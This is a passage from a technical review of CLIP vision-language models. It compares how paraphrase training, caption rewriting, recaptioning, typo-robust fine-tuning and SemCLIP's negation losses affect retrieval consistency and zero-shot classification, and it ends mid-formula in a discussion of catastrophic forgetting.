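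To measure robustness, Kim and colleagues used 4,155 COCO queries with paraphrases that GPT-3 had written and people had checked. The model searches the same images with both versions of a query. If $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ images for the two versions, the average overlap of the top ten is

$$\text{AO@10} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

An overlap of 100% means that both queries return the same ten images in the same order, whether or not they are the right ones. The table shows the results for five pretrained models, all ViT-B/32:

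| Starting model | Overlap, before → after | ImageNet, before → after | Change on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 67.2 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 63.5 | +0.1 |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 67.6 → 71.3 | 60.2 → 60.8 | +0.6 |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 70.6 → 73.2 | 66.5 → 65.5 | −1.0 |
| OpenCLIP-RoBERTa, 2 billion pairs | 72.5 → 74.5 | 61.8 → 61.4 | −0.4 |
| LaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 69.9 → 73.5 | 64.5 → 64.5 | 0.0 |

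All five models became 2 to 5 points more consistent. Their ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.1 points on average, and the best classifier lost the most.

Before fine-tuning, OpenCLIP-RoBERTa was the most consistent model but not the best classifier. Its text encoder was initialized from RoBERTa, a language model. The model had higher overlap than the ordinary OpenCLIP model trained on the same 2 billion pairs, but its ImageNet accuracy was 4.7 points lower. Judging by the checkpoint names, it trained on only about a third as many examples, which may explain the lower accuracy.

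### The fine-tuned baseline classifies as well as ParaCLIP

Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP with other combinations of losses, including a baseline that used the same images and their original captions:

| Pairs matched in fine-tuning | Overlap | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP) | 67.2 | 63.4 |
| Images with captions (baseline) | 68.9 | 63.7 |
| Images with captions and first paraphrases | 70.4 | 64.0 |
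| Images with captions and both paraphrases | 71.3 | 64.1 |
| Images with captions; captions with first paraphrases | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Images with captions; both text-to-text losses | 69.6 | 63.1 |
| Images with second paraphrases; both text-to-text losses (ParaCLIP) | 72.2 | 63.5 |
| Both text-to-text losses only | 70.5 | 56.7 |

ParaCLIP is 3.3 points more consistent than the baseline but 0.2 points less accurate on ImageNet. In this direct test, robustness to paraphrase did not improve classification. Kamath and colleagues got a similar result with hard positives, which slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy.

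A model trained with the paraphrases only as extra captions for the images was 0.4 points more accurate than the baseline and had almost three quarters of ParaCLIP's advantage in consistency. Adding the text-to-text losses to the baseline lowered accuracy, first to 63.5% and then to 63.1%. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

In the last row, training only on pairs of texts had a much larger effect, making the model 3.3 points more consistent than CLIP but 6.7 points less accurate. Because the loss includes no images, the embeddings of different wordings for a dog can move closer together while all of them move away from the embeddings of dog pictures. A model can therefore become more robust to paraphrase while getting worse at classification.

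Kim and colleagues suspect that small batches caused some of the losses in accuracy. Raising the batch size from 256 to 3,072 improved both classification and retrieval, and OpenAI trained CLIP with batches ten times that size. Kim's team lacked the computing power to test this further.

Ordinary fine-tuning did no damage here, but it lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 10 points when Kamath and colleagues trained on COCO. The much wider range of subjects in web pictures probably helped, as did the frozen image encoder and low learning rate.

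### LaCLIP: rewriting captions before pretraining

Ordinary CLIP training randomly crops each image every time it appears but never changes its caption. *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites* (Fan, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LaCLIP (Language augmented CLIP), which varies the captions as well.

They used LLaMA to write four new versions of every caption. This version of LLaMA had no training in following instructions, so each prompt included three examples of a caption and its rewrite, followed by the caption to be rewritten. The examples came from four sources, and LLaMA wrote one version in the style of each:

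- ChatGPT's rewrites of captions.
- Rewrites by Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.
- Pairs of COCO captions that different people had written for the same picture.
- Rewrites by people who could see the picture.

One of the ChatGPT examples turns "man driving a car through the mountains" into "A man confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views." LLaMA had no access to the images.

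Each time an image comes up in training, LaCLIP picks its text at random, with equal probability, from the original caption and the four rewrites, so the original is used only a fifth of the time. The loss is the same as CLIP's, and training takes the same amount of compute, apart from what is needed to generate the rewrites.

Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and LaCLIP on the same images with the same settings. RedCaps is a set of pictures and captions from Reddit, and the last column shows the share of CLIP's ImageNet errors that LaCLIP eliminated:

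| Training set | Image-text pairs | Image encoder | CLIP, ImageNet | LaCLIP, ImageNet | Gain in points | Errors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 2.8 million | ViT-B/16 | 15.8% | 21.5% | 5.7 | 7% |
| CC12M | 10.0 million | ViT-B/16 | 40.2% | 48.4% | 8.2 | 14% |
| RedCaps | 11.7 million | ViT-B/16 | 42.9% | 46.2% | 3.3 | 6% |
| LAION-400M | 340 million | ViT-B/32 | 62.0% | 64.4% | 2.4 | 6% |
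| LAION-400M | 340 million | ViT-B/16 | 67.0% | 69.3% | 2.3 | 7% |

Average accuracy on 15 other classification tasks also rose, from 20.6% to 24.6% with CC3M, from 38.8% to 46.2% with CC12M, and from 42.6% to 45.0% with RedCaps. Results on individual tasks were less predictable. With LAION-400M, accuracy on German traffic signs rose from 36.9% to 49.4% for the ViT-B/32 model but fell by 0.1 points for ViT-B/16.

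The gain in points is smallest on the largest dataset, but it does not shrink steadily as datasets get larger. CC12M benefited more than the much smaller CC3M, and more than twice as much as the similarly sized RedCaps. The gain equals 6% to 7% of CLIP's errors on every dataset except CC12M. The kind of caption probably matters as well as the number, since CC12M's captions come from the descriptions websites attach to images, while Reddit users wrote those in RedCaps.

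The gain also depends on the size of the image encoder. For models trained on CC12M, it fell from 9.4 points with a small encoder to 8.2 with the medium one in the table and 5.1 with a large one. The small LaCLIP model reached 46.3%, compared with 44.0% for the large CLIP model.

### Why rewording helps in pretraining

There are at least three possible reasons why LaCLIP classifies better. It may have learned to give the same embedding to different wordings of a caption, the rewrites may have kept the text encoder from memorising a fixed set of captions, or the new captions may have been clearer than the originals.

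Fan and colleagues compared LLaMA's rewrites with two older ways of varying a text. One makes random word-level edits, such as replacing words with synonyms or deleting them. The other, back-translation, translates the caption into another language and back. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after training on CC12M with different numbers of new versions per caption:

| New versions per caption | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
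|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 40.2% | 40.2% | 41.1% | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 40.2% | 40.1% | 41.0% | 41.5% | 41.6% |
| LLaMA's rewrites | 40.2% | 44.5% | 46.5% | 47.7% | 48.4% |

Back-translation added at most 1.4 points, even though it usually keeps the meaning while changing some of the words, which should teach a model that different wordings can mean the same thing. LLaMA's rewrites change the whole structure of the sentence and added more. Fan and colleagues attribute the larger gain to this greater variety.

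Many of those rewrites are not true paraphrases. One caption describes a handmade mirror in a wooden frame with a green apple reflected in it. Its rewrites include "a mirror on a table" and "Green apple, still life, studio photography, abstract background". A rewrite of a caption about a railway station adds night and fog, which the original doesn't mention. A text encoder that learned to treat all these versions as equivalent would miss real differences in meaning.

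Using a larger language model to rewrite the captions did not help either. With one rewrite per caption, accuracy was 44.5% with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 44.4% with the 65-billion-parameter version. Accuracy also varied little with the style of the examples, from 44.5% to 45.1% across the four sources. If faithful paraphrasing produced the gain, a better language model should have produced a larger one.

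Tests by Kim and colleagues give stronger evidence against invariance as the explanation. They compared LaCLIP with the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M without rewrites, and then fine-tuned LaCLIP with their own paraphrase losses. The sentence similarity score in this table is the correlation between the model's similarities and human ratings, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven tests:

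| Model | Overlap for paraphrased queries | Sentence similarity | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 67.6 | 67.2 | 60.2% |
| LaCLIP, LAION-400M | 69.9 | 58.8 | 64.5% |
| LaCLIP after ParaCLIP fine-tuning | 73.5 | 71.4 | 64.5% |

LaCLIP gives slightly more consistent search results than OpenCLIP, but its embeddings are much less reliable for judging whether sentences mean the same thing. Its loss never compares two texts directly, so training does not directly push paraphrases together. When ParaCLIP added losses that compare texts, the scores for search consistency and sentence similarity both rose sharply, but ImageNet accuracy did not change, so LaCLIP's poor handling of paraphrase had evidently not been limiting its ImageNet accuracy.

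Part of LaCLIP's gain is in the image encoder. Fan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the image embeddings, without using the text encoder. For the CC12M models, the classifier's ImageNet accuracy was 70.3% with CLIP's embeddings and 72.3% with LaCLIP's. The image encoder could have learned more from varied descriptions of each picture. Better handling of class prompts cannot explain the improvement. For RedCaps, the gain on this test was only 0.1 points, so the benefit there probably came from the text encoder or from a better match between the two encoders.

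A stronger text encoder can explain only some of the gain. Starting CLIP's text encoder from the weights of BERT, a pretrained language model, raised ImageNet accuracy on CC12M from 40.2% to 42.9%, a gain about a third the size of LaCLIP's.

That leaves more varied text as the best explanation, though it is hard to separate from cleaner text. CLIP trained on each CC12M caption 35 times. LaCLIP had five versions of each caption and trained on each version about seven times on average, which should reduce memorisation. But the rewrites also turned some lists of keywords into sentences that look more like class prompts. One way to separate the two effects would be to replace every caption with a single rewrite.

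### Good classification without sensitivity to negation

The supplement to *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* compares LaCLIP with OpenAI's CLIP and with CoN-CLIP. Combining its results for captions of different lengths gives LaCLIP an accuracy of about 65.6% on CC-Neg. For the ViT-B/32 models:

| Model | Mean accuracy, eight datasets | ImageNet | CC-Neg | Accuracy delta (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
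| CLIP | 71.1% | 63.4% | 65.7% | 0.98 |
| LaCLIP | 75.8% | 62.0% | 65.6% | −0.99 |
| CoN-CLIP | 74.0% | 63.4% | 99.7% | 62.03 |

LaCLIP has the highest average accuracy of the three, but its CC-Neg score and Δ are no better than CLIP's.

LaCLIP's lead over CLIP in this table does not measure the effect of rewording, because the two models were trained on different images. More than half of the lead comes from Stanford Cars, where LaCLIP scored 80.0% and CLIP 58.3%. LaCLIP's LAION training data may be better for recognising cars. On ImageNet, LaCLIP scored lower than CLIP, but it also scored 2.4 points lower than Fan and colleagues reported for the same kind of model. Different prompts or a software mismatch could have caused this 2.4-point difference.

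Rewording added 2.4 points on ImageNet when the training images were identical, which is the fair comparison. Together, the two studies show that rewording captions can improve classification while leaving the model insensitive to negation. LaCLIP is also no more sensitive than CLIP to other small changes of meaning. On SugarCrepe, it averaged 68.7% across the seven types of false caption, compared with 72.7% for CLIP, though the difference in training images affects this comparison too.

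### New captions written from the images

Another way to improve captions is to generate them from the images with a captioning model. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* (2023) notes that, unlike LaCLIP's approach, this can produce a relevant description even when the original text has nothing to do with the picture.

In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) generated new captions for the roughly 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B, using a captioning model they built from CLIP's image encoder and the language model LLaMA-3. The new captions were almost five times as long as the originals on average. GPT-4V, a multimodal language model, rated the new captions 4.14 out of 5 for fluency and fit to the image, and the originals 3.71.

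They then trained ViT-B/16 models on different mixtures, choosing at random between the original and the new caption each time an image came up. The last column shows how often the right COCO image ranked first for a caption:

| Share of original captions | ImageNet | COCO image search, recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 41.4% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 42.7% |
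| 80% | 69.2% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 37.7% |

Adding new captions, which GPT-4V judged better than the originals, improved image search by up to 5 points. But every mixture of new and original captions lowered ImageNet accuracy, and using only new captions cut it almost in half.

The new captions often leave out the names a model must learn for classification. One picture's original caption is "Western Kingbird", and the new one describes "A small, gray and yellow bird with a black beak and black eyes". Someone searching for a picture may find the description useful, but a model cannot learn the species' name from it. This probably explains why even a small share of original captions helped so much.

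It may also explain why LaCLIP did better. LaCLIP uses original captions only 20% of the time, and Li and colleagues' model scored 7 points lower on ImageNet with that same share. But LLaMA rewrites the original text, so a name in the caption has a good chance of surviving. There was also less need to vary the original captions in the DataComp-1B experiments, because the models saw each image only about twice, compared with 30 to 40 times in the LaCLIP experiments.

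The small loss from training with 80% original captions appeared at every model size. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to 60.2% for the small model, from 69.7% to 69.2% for the medium one and from 74.1% to 73.8% for the large one. A larger text encoder raised each model slightly above its original-caption baseline, to 61.7%, 69.8% and 74.2%. Li and colleagues did not report results for the larger text encoders trained on original captions alone, so the extra capacity could account for the whole recovery.

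*CLIPS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that short synthetic captions generally work much better than full-length ones, so its method gives the text encoder only part of each caption. The paper reports large improvements in image and text retrieval, which is also where recaptioning helped in the DataComp-1B experiments.

### LEAF: training against typos

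Changing one character usually keeps the meaning of a sentence, so typos are a simple case of rewording. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, fine-tuned CLIP text encoders to withstand them. Their method, LEAF, tries to give an edited sentence the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unedited one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{S'} \lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i) - f_\theta(S') \rVert^2$$

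Here $S_i$ is a training sentence, $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ is the original text encoder, $f_\theta$ is the encoder being trained, and $S'$ is any version of $S_i$ with one character added, removed or replaced. The maximum means the model trains on the most harmful edit. Finding that edit exactly would take too long, so LEAF tries a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position where it does the most harm, and then tries 50 random characters there.

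The starting checkpoint is a fair baseline for LEAF, unlike for most fine-tuning methods. Without the edits, the encoder would already match its target exactly and training would change nothing. Any change in accuracy therefore comes from training on the edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested robustness on AG-News, where the model sorts news texts into four topics by comparing each text with one picture per topic. An attack searches for the single-character edit that makes the model choose the wrong topic. The table shows accuracy before and after LEAF, with the ordinary image encoder:

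| Model | AG-News under attack | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 44.7% → 60.1% | 76.4% → 73.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 37.6% → 50.2% | 77.2% → 77.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 35.8% → 47.4% | 77.8% → 76.3% |

All three models became much more robust to typos, but their image classification accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.0 points. Their accuracy on unedited news texts hardly changed.

When training these models, LEAF rejects edits that create a new English word. A single character can turn "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" or "wave" into "pave", and training on such edits would teach the encoder to give the same embedding to words with different meanings. The check relies on a dictionary and misses some cases, such as "grass" becoming "grads".

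Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured the effect of this restriction on a ViT-L/14 model whose image encoder was already robust to small changes in the pixels. The second column shows how many positions, and then how many characters, the training tried for each edit:

| Edits in training | Options tried | AG-News under attack | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.5% | 74.7% |
| One edit, any | 1 | 57.6% | 74.7% |
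| One edit, any | 50 | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| One edit, no new words | 1 | 54.4% | 74.7% |
| One edit, no new words | 10 | 59.9% | 74.8% |
| One edit, no new words | 50 | 63.2% | 72.6% |
| Two edits, any | 50 | 67.8% | 53.3% |
| Two edits, no new words | 50 | 63.5% | 70.5% |

With 50 options and one edit, the restriction reduced the drop in ImageNet accuracy from 9.2 points to 2.1, and lowered robustness by only 3 points. With two edits, unrestricted training lowered ImageNet accuracy by more than 21 points. When there are more options, training is more likely to use an edit that changes the meaning, because such edits move the embedding furthest.

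In the milder settings, robustness improved without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Random edits without any search raised accuracy under attack by 10 to 13 points and left ImageNet accuracy at 74.7%, while a restricted search over ten options raised accuracy under attack by 15 points. But with a single edit, ImageNet accuracy never rose by more than 0.1 points in these settings. The best ImageNet accuracy with two edits was 75.5%, from a restricted search over two options, but a gain of 0.8 points in one of many settings is weak evidence of a benefit.

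Unrestricted training also moves the class prompts closer together. For ten ImageNet classes, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the average distance between the embeddings of "a photo of a" prompts fell significantly as the edits became more harmful. If the text encoder gives "bear" and "beer" the same embedding, no image encoder can restore the distinction between them.

### Do accuracy and wording become less dependent on each other?

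Paraphrase training could still be useful if it made accuracy steadier across prompt templates or synonyms for class names, even without raising the best score. Kim and colleagues did not test this for ParaCLIP. They report one ImageNet figure per model, and their robustness test uses search queries. Fan and colleagues averaged LaCLIP's class embeddings over 7 or 80 templates, so their results don't show how accuracy varies between templates. The LEAF experiments used edited news texts and search queries, but not edited ImageNet class prompts.

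Consistent search results do not show whether zero-shot classification will improve. A new template can shift the scores of all the class prompts together without changing their order, and a model that handles most rewordings well could still make mistakes if the template shifts the scores of two similar classes by slightly different amounts.

Synonyms are a harder test than templates because replacing "sofa" with "couch" changes the prompt for only one class, so even a small shift in that class's embedding can change the prediction. ParaCLIP's training should help, because its second paraphrases are written to avoid the words of the first. In one example from Kim and colleagues, ParaCLIP returned the same images for "a man slicing a small pizza" and "a guy cutting a tiny pizza", while CLIP did not.

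CoN-CLIP provides the closest evidence on templates. It seems to depend less on its template than CLIP does, even though it was not trained on paraphrases, so a test of ParaCLIP would need to include the baseline fine-tuned on the original captions. Both models could classify the same images with each template separately and with several names for each class. This would show whether the paraphrases reduce the spread in accuracy across templates and names or only increase the overlap between search results.

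## SemCLIP: training on paraphrase and negation together

SemCLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder Ngan and colleagues trained on paraphrases and false captions together. They report in their November 2025 abstract that its robustness "extends to downstream zero-shot classification tasks", with one version of SemCLIP beating CLIP on all five datasets tested. This comparison uses the accuracy delta (Δ), not accuracy with ordinary prompts, and SemCLIP's ordinary accuracy is well below the published accuracy of its starting checkpoint. Higher ordinary accuracy would have been the most direct evidence so far that robustness to changes of wording helps classification.

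Ngan and colleagues describe their paper as the first to study negation and paraphrase together. Kamath and colleagues had already trained on hard negatives and hard positives together, but they made their false captions by replacing and swapping words.

### False captions instead of negations

Each training example has an image and three captions: the original $c$, a paraphrase $c^+$ and a negated caption $c^-$. Microsoft's language model Phi-4 wrote the two new captions. A second language model, Mistral 7B, then checked whether the paraphrase kept the meaning and whether the negated caption contradicted or misrepresented the original. If a caption failed, the checking step supplied an alternative. Ngan and colleagues chose two models with different training so that they would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

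The prompt for the negated caption asks for "a completely false version of this sentence" and does not mention negation. To take an invented example, "A dog sleeps on a sofa" could become "No dog is sleeping on the sofa", but it could also become "A cat runs across a field". A model can reject the cat caption by matching nouns to objects, which CLIP already does well, without learning what "no" means. SemCLIP therefore learns from contradictions in general, not just negations. It also never trains on a negated caption that is true, so nothing discourages it from rejecting every caption that contains "no".

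Ngan and colleagues trained and tested separate models on two datasets, CC-Neg and SugarCrepe++. Both already contain false captions, and those in CC-Neg all use "no", "not" or "without". The paper does not make clear whether its tests use these captions or the newly generated ones, so its scores may not be comparable with other papers' scores on the same datasets.

All the models start from an open ViT-B/32 checkpoint that Cherti and colleagues trained on two billion image-text pairs. The image encoder stays frozen, while the text encoder trains for 200 epochs (passes through the data). The learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the rate of 10⁻⁶ that *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* used for CoN-CLIP. Every run used the same random seed, so the effect of chance on the results was not measured.

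### Losses along one or two directions

SemCLIP keeps CLIP's contrastive loss for the images and their original captions. Its two new losses compare captions only with each other, and only along $n$ directions in the embedding space, where $n$ is 1 or 2. Ngan and colleagues draw these directions at random, then make them perpendicular to each other and give each a length of 1. Letting training change the directions brought no improvement, so in most respects the method works just as well with them fixed.

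If $V$ is the matrix with the directions as its columns and $t$ is the embedding of a caption, the projection of the caption is

$$p(t) = V^\top t$$

This is a list of $n$ numbers, while the embedding itself has 512. Let $t$, $t^+$ and $t^-$ be the embeddings of the original caption, its paraphrase and its negated version. The new losses are

$$L_{\text{paraphrase}} = 1 - \cos\big(p(t),\, p(t^+)\big)$$

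$$L_{\text{negation}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(p(t),\, p(t^-))\big)$$

The paraphrase loss is zero when the two projections point in the same direction. The negation loss is zero when the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. The total loss is a weighted average:

$$L = \frac{\alpha L_{\text{contrastive}} + \beta L_{\text{paraphrase}} + \gamma L_{\text{negation}}}{\alpha+\beta+\gamma}$$

Ngan and colleagues set each weight to either 0 or 1, which switches the corresponding loss off or on.

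The next table shows how this works with two directions and invented numbers of realistic size. The original caption projects to (0.06, 0.02).

| Caption compared with the original | Projection | Cosine | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | (0.05, 0.03) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Negated caption, before training | (0.06, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Negated caption, after training | (−0.02, 0.06) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

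Training has reduced the negation loss to zero, but the negated caption's embedding has moved by only about 0.09, in a space where embeddings have length 1. Two random directions out of 512 account for 0.4% of an embedding's squared length on average, so a model can satisfy both new losses while leaving almost all of each embedding unchanged. Neither loss uses images, so neither directly lowers the score between an image and a false caption. CoN-CLIP's losses do compare negated captions with images, and ParaCLIP's text-to-text losses compare whole embeddings.

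With one direction, the formulas have a more basic problem, which is that the gradient of both new losses is zero. Each projection is then a single number, and the cosine of two single numbers is +1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ. Ngan and colleagues describe this as a binary signal that separates paraphrase from negation. The gradient measures how the loss responds to tiny changes in the weights, and a tiny change almost never flips a sign. If the code follows the published formulas, SemCLIP with one direction learns from the contrastive loss alone and should behave much like the fine-tuned baseline.

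The results on SugarCrepe++ fit this. The baseline matches 64.2% of original captions correctly. SemCLIP reaches 64.6% with one direction and only 48.2% with two.

### What each loss contributes

Ngan and colleagues compared four combinations of losses. The table's columns for original captions and paraphrases show how often the model finds the one correct match among all the test examples (22,825 for CC-Neg).

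| Dataset | Losses | Original captions | Paraphrases | Original over negated | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Neg | Contrastive only (baseline) | 33.1% | 21.9% | 68.1% | 30.4 |
| CC-Neg | With paraphrase loss | 33.0% | 23.0% | 66.8% | 29.9 |
| CC-Neg | With negation loss | 33.0% | 20.1% | 75.6% | 34.8 |
| CC-Neg | With both (SemCLIP) | 33.1% | 21.0% | 78.1% | 36.8 |
| SugarCrepe++ | Contrastive only (baseline) | 64.2% | 60.0% | 82.7% | 63.2 |
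| SugarCrepe++ | With paraphrase loss | 63.6% | 59.1% | 82.3% | 62.4 |
| SugarCrepe++ | With negation loss | 53.3% | 46.7% | 80.8% | 53.9 |
| SugarCrepe++ | With both (SemCLIP) | 57.3% | 53.1% | 82.8% | 58.6 |

The composite score is the average of the other three, after rescaling original-over-negated accuracy so that guessing (50%) counts as 0.

On CC-Neg, SemCLIP rejects false captions 10 points more often than the baseline and is just as good at matching original captions. It is slightly worse than the baseline at matching paraphrases, although it was trained on them. The whole rise in the composite score therefore comes from negation. The only model that improved on paraphrases was the one trained with the paraphrase loss alone, which gained 1.1 points.

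On SugarCrepe++, SemCLIP loses about 7 points on both original captions and paraphrases and gains nothing on negation. The paper describes SemCLIP's composite score as marginally the best, but in the table it is 4.6 points below the baseline. SemCLIP leads only in original-over-negated accuracy, by 0.1 points.

The best argument for combining the losses is the comparison between SemCLIP and the model with only the negation loss. On SugarCrepe++, the negation loss alone lowers accuracy by 10.9 points on original captions and 13.3 on paraphrases. Adding the paraphrase loss recovers more than a third of the first drop and almost half of the second. On CC-Neg, it raises original-over-negated accuracy by 2.5 points and accuracy on paraphrases by 0.9. The paraphrase loss seems to limit the damage from training on false captions, much as hard positives reduced oversensitivity in Kamath and colleagues'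 experiments.

These results do not allow a comparison with most other work on SugarCrepe++, because Ngan and colleagues do not report the benchmark's usual measure.

### Averages that hide a sharper trade-off

The table summarises 25 training runs, which is consistent with one run for the baseline and eight for each of the other three combinations. Ngan and colleagues varied three settings with two options each, giving eight variants: the number of directions, whether training can change them, and whether to normalise the projections. The SemCLIP figures are therefore probably averages over eight runs. Half of those runs would have used a single direction, for which the new losses should have no effect.

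The paper's appendix supports this reading. It reports a peak original-over-negated accuracy of 89.1% for SemCLIP on CC-Neg, 11 points above the table's 78.1%. The midpoint between this peak and the baseline's 68.1% is 78.6%, very close to the table's figure. For original captions on SugarCrepe++, the midpoint between the one-direction and two-direction results is 56.4%, and the table has 57.3%.

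If so, SemCLIP with two directions is considerably better at rejecting false captions than its headline result suggests. But it is also worse at matching original captions, falling 16 points below the baseline on SugarCrepe++, compared with 7 points for the average. These results call for caution because the appendix also puts the baseline's original-over-negated accuracy on CC-Neg below 50%, which contradicts the 68.1% in the table.

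### What "better than CLIP" refers to

Ngan and colleagues tested zero-shot classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers102, Food-101 and Oxford Pets, using the same ordinary and negated prompts as CoN-CLIP's Δ test.

The chart supporting the abstract's claim shows Δ, not ordinary accuracy. SemCLIP has the largest Δ on all five datasets after training on SugarCrepe++, and on three of them after training on CC-Neg. As with CoN-CLIP, a larger Δ does not show that the model is a better classifier.

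The "CLIP" in this comparison is also the baseline fine-tuned for the same 200 epochs, so a lead over it does not mean that SemCLIP beats the released checkpoint. This version of SemCLIP was fine-tuned on SugarCrepe++ from an already pretrained model, although the abstract describes it as "pre-trained on Sugarcrepe++".

The paper shows the baseline's ordinary accuracy only as bars in two appendix charts. In the accompanying discussion, it claims that SemCLIP has the largest Δ, but does not claim that SemCLIP has the highest ordinary accuracy.

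Training SemCLIP on CC-Neg raised original-over-negated accuracy by 10 points over the baseline, while training it on SugarCrepe++ raised it by 0.1. Yet the SugarCrepe++ version has the more consistent lead in Δ and higher ordinary accuracy on all five datasets. Ngan and colleagues had expected better original-over-negated accuracy to improve downstream results. This comparison gives no sign of such a benefit, but it doesn't prove that learning to reject false captions harms classification, because the training captions also differ.

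### A large drop from the starting checkpoint

The paper does list SemCLIP's ordinary accuracy in a table, beside the results for CoN-CLIP. Cherti and colleagues had already tested the starting checkpoint on four of the five datasets:

| Dataset | Starting checkpoint | SemCLIP, trained on CC-Neg | SemCLIP, trained on SugarCrepe++ | CoN-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.65% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 90.45% |
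| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 62.5% | 66.5% | 62.31% |
| Flowers102 | 72.35% | 36.0% | 37.5% | 64.74% |
| Oxford Pets | 89.81% | 53.5% | 69.5% | 81.66% |
| Food-101 | – | 50.7% | 62.7% | 83.39% |

SemCLIP scores below its starting checkpoint in all eight comparisons. The drops are small for the ten everyday classes of CIFAR-10 and very large for flower species and pet breeds. On Oxford Pets, the model makes three times as many mistakes as the checkpoint after training on SugarCrepe++, and four and a half times as many after training on CC-Neg.

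Some of the gap comes from the prompts. Cherti and colleagues averaged several templates for each class, while Ngan and colleagues used one. The results for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 give an idea of how much this can lower accuracy. On Flowers102 and Oxford Pets, that model scored 6 to 7 points lower in the CoN-CLIP study, which probably used a single plain template, than in the tests by Oh and colleagues. SemCLIP lost much more, about 35 points on Flowers102 and 20 to 36 on Oxford Pets.

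The evidence for a real loss is weaker on CIFAR-100. CLIP's ViT-B/16 baseline in the CoN-CLIP study was 15 points below OpenAI's published figure, so a difference in test setup could explain SemCLIP's entire loss of 9 to 13 points. The losses of 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 could also come from the prompts.

SemCLIP beats CoN-CLIP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as Ngan and colleagues point out, but probably because it started from a better checkpoint. CoN-CLIP improved on OpenAI's CLIP on both datasets, while SemCLIP started from a model with higher published scores and fell below them after training.

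The SemCLIP paper suggests that results were weak on Flowers102, Food-101 and Oxford Pets because learning about negation and paraphrase may not be enough to distinguish objects that look very similar. That would explain why accuracy did not rise, but not why it fell so far. The starting checkpoint could already tell most of these flowers and breeds apart, and SemCLIP has the same image encoder. Any loss not caused by the difference in prompts must therefore come from changes in the class prompt embeddings.

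### Is it forgetting?

A likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier knowledge as it learns from new data. If the training captions rarely name a flower species, updates to the weights can shift the embedding of that name, and little in the training data corrects the shift.

Other studies have seen this pattern after much shorter training. Yamaguchi, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Post-pre-training for Modality Alignment in Vision-Language Foundation Models*, trained both encoders of OpenAI's ViT-B/32 on COCO captions with the ordinary contrastive loss. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a single epoch:

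| Dataset | Before | After one epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 59.75% | 46.28% | −13.5 |
| Stanford Cars | 60.07% | 47.63% | −12.4 |
| Oxford Pets | 81.79% | 70.13% | −11.7 |
| Food-101 | 80.21% | 70.31% | −9.9 |
| ImageNet | 59.04% | 52.96% | −6.1 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 52.74% | 45.75% | −7.0 |

When they trained the model to reproduce its own earlier outputs instead, the average stayed at about 53%, so the damage came from the contrastive objective rather than from further training itself. The size of the loss also varied by checkpoint. OpenAI's larger ViT-L/14 lost about 1 point on average, while two large OpenCLIP models lost 11 and 14. SemCLIP also starts from an OpenCLIP model, though a much smaller one.

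*CLIP-FMoE* (2026) reports a similar result for a ViT-L/14 model trained on longer captions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average accuracy over 11 datasets by almost 4 points, with the clearest losses on fine-grained categories such as aircraft models.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues blame small batches, which contain too few wrong captions for the model to learn from. They used 512 pairs per batch, far fewer than in CLIP's original training, and accuracy improved with larger batches but was still below the starting level at 2,048. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, argue that the main problem is the temperature $\tau$. They trained the image encoder of a ViT-B/16 model for one epoch on CC3M, with the text encoder frozen, and varied only the temperature:

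| Temperature | Average accuracy, 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| No further training | 61.82% |
| 0.07 | 57.90% |
| 0.03 | 61.51% |
| 0.02 | 62.57% |
| 0.01 | 62.90% |
| 0.007 | 62.72% |
| 0.005 | 62.36% |

The gradient explains the difference. If the right caption's similarity to an image exceeds a wrong caption's by a margin $m$, the gradient on the wrong caption's score is at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\,e^{-m/\tau}$$

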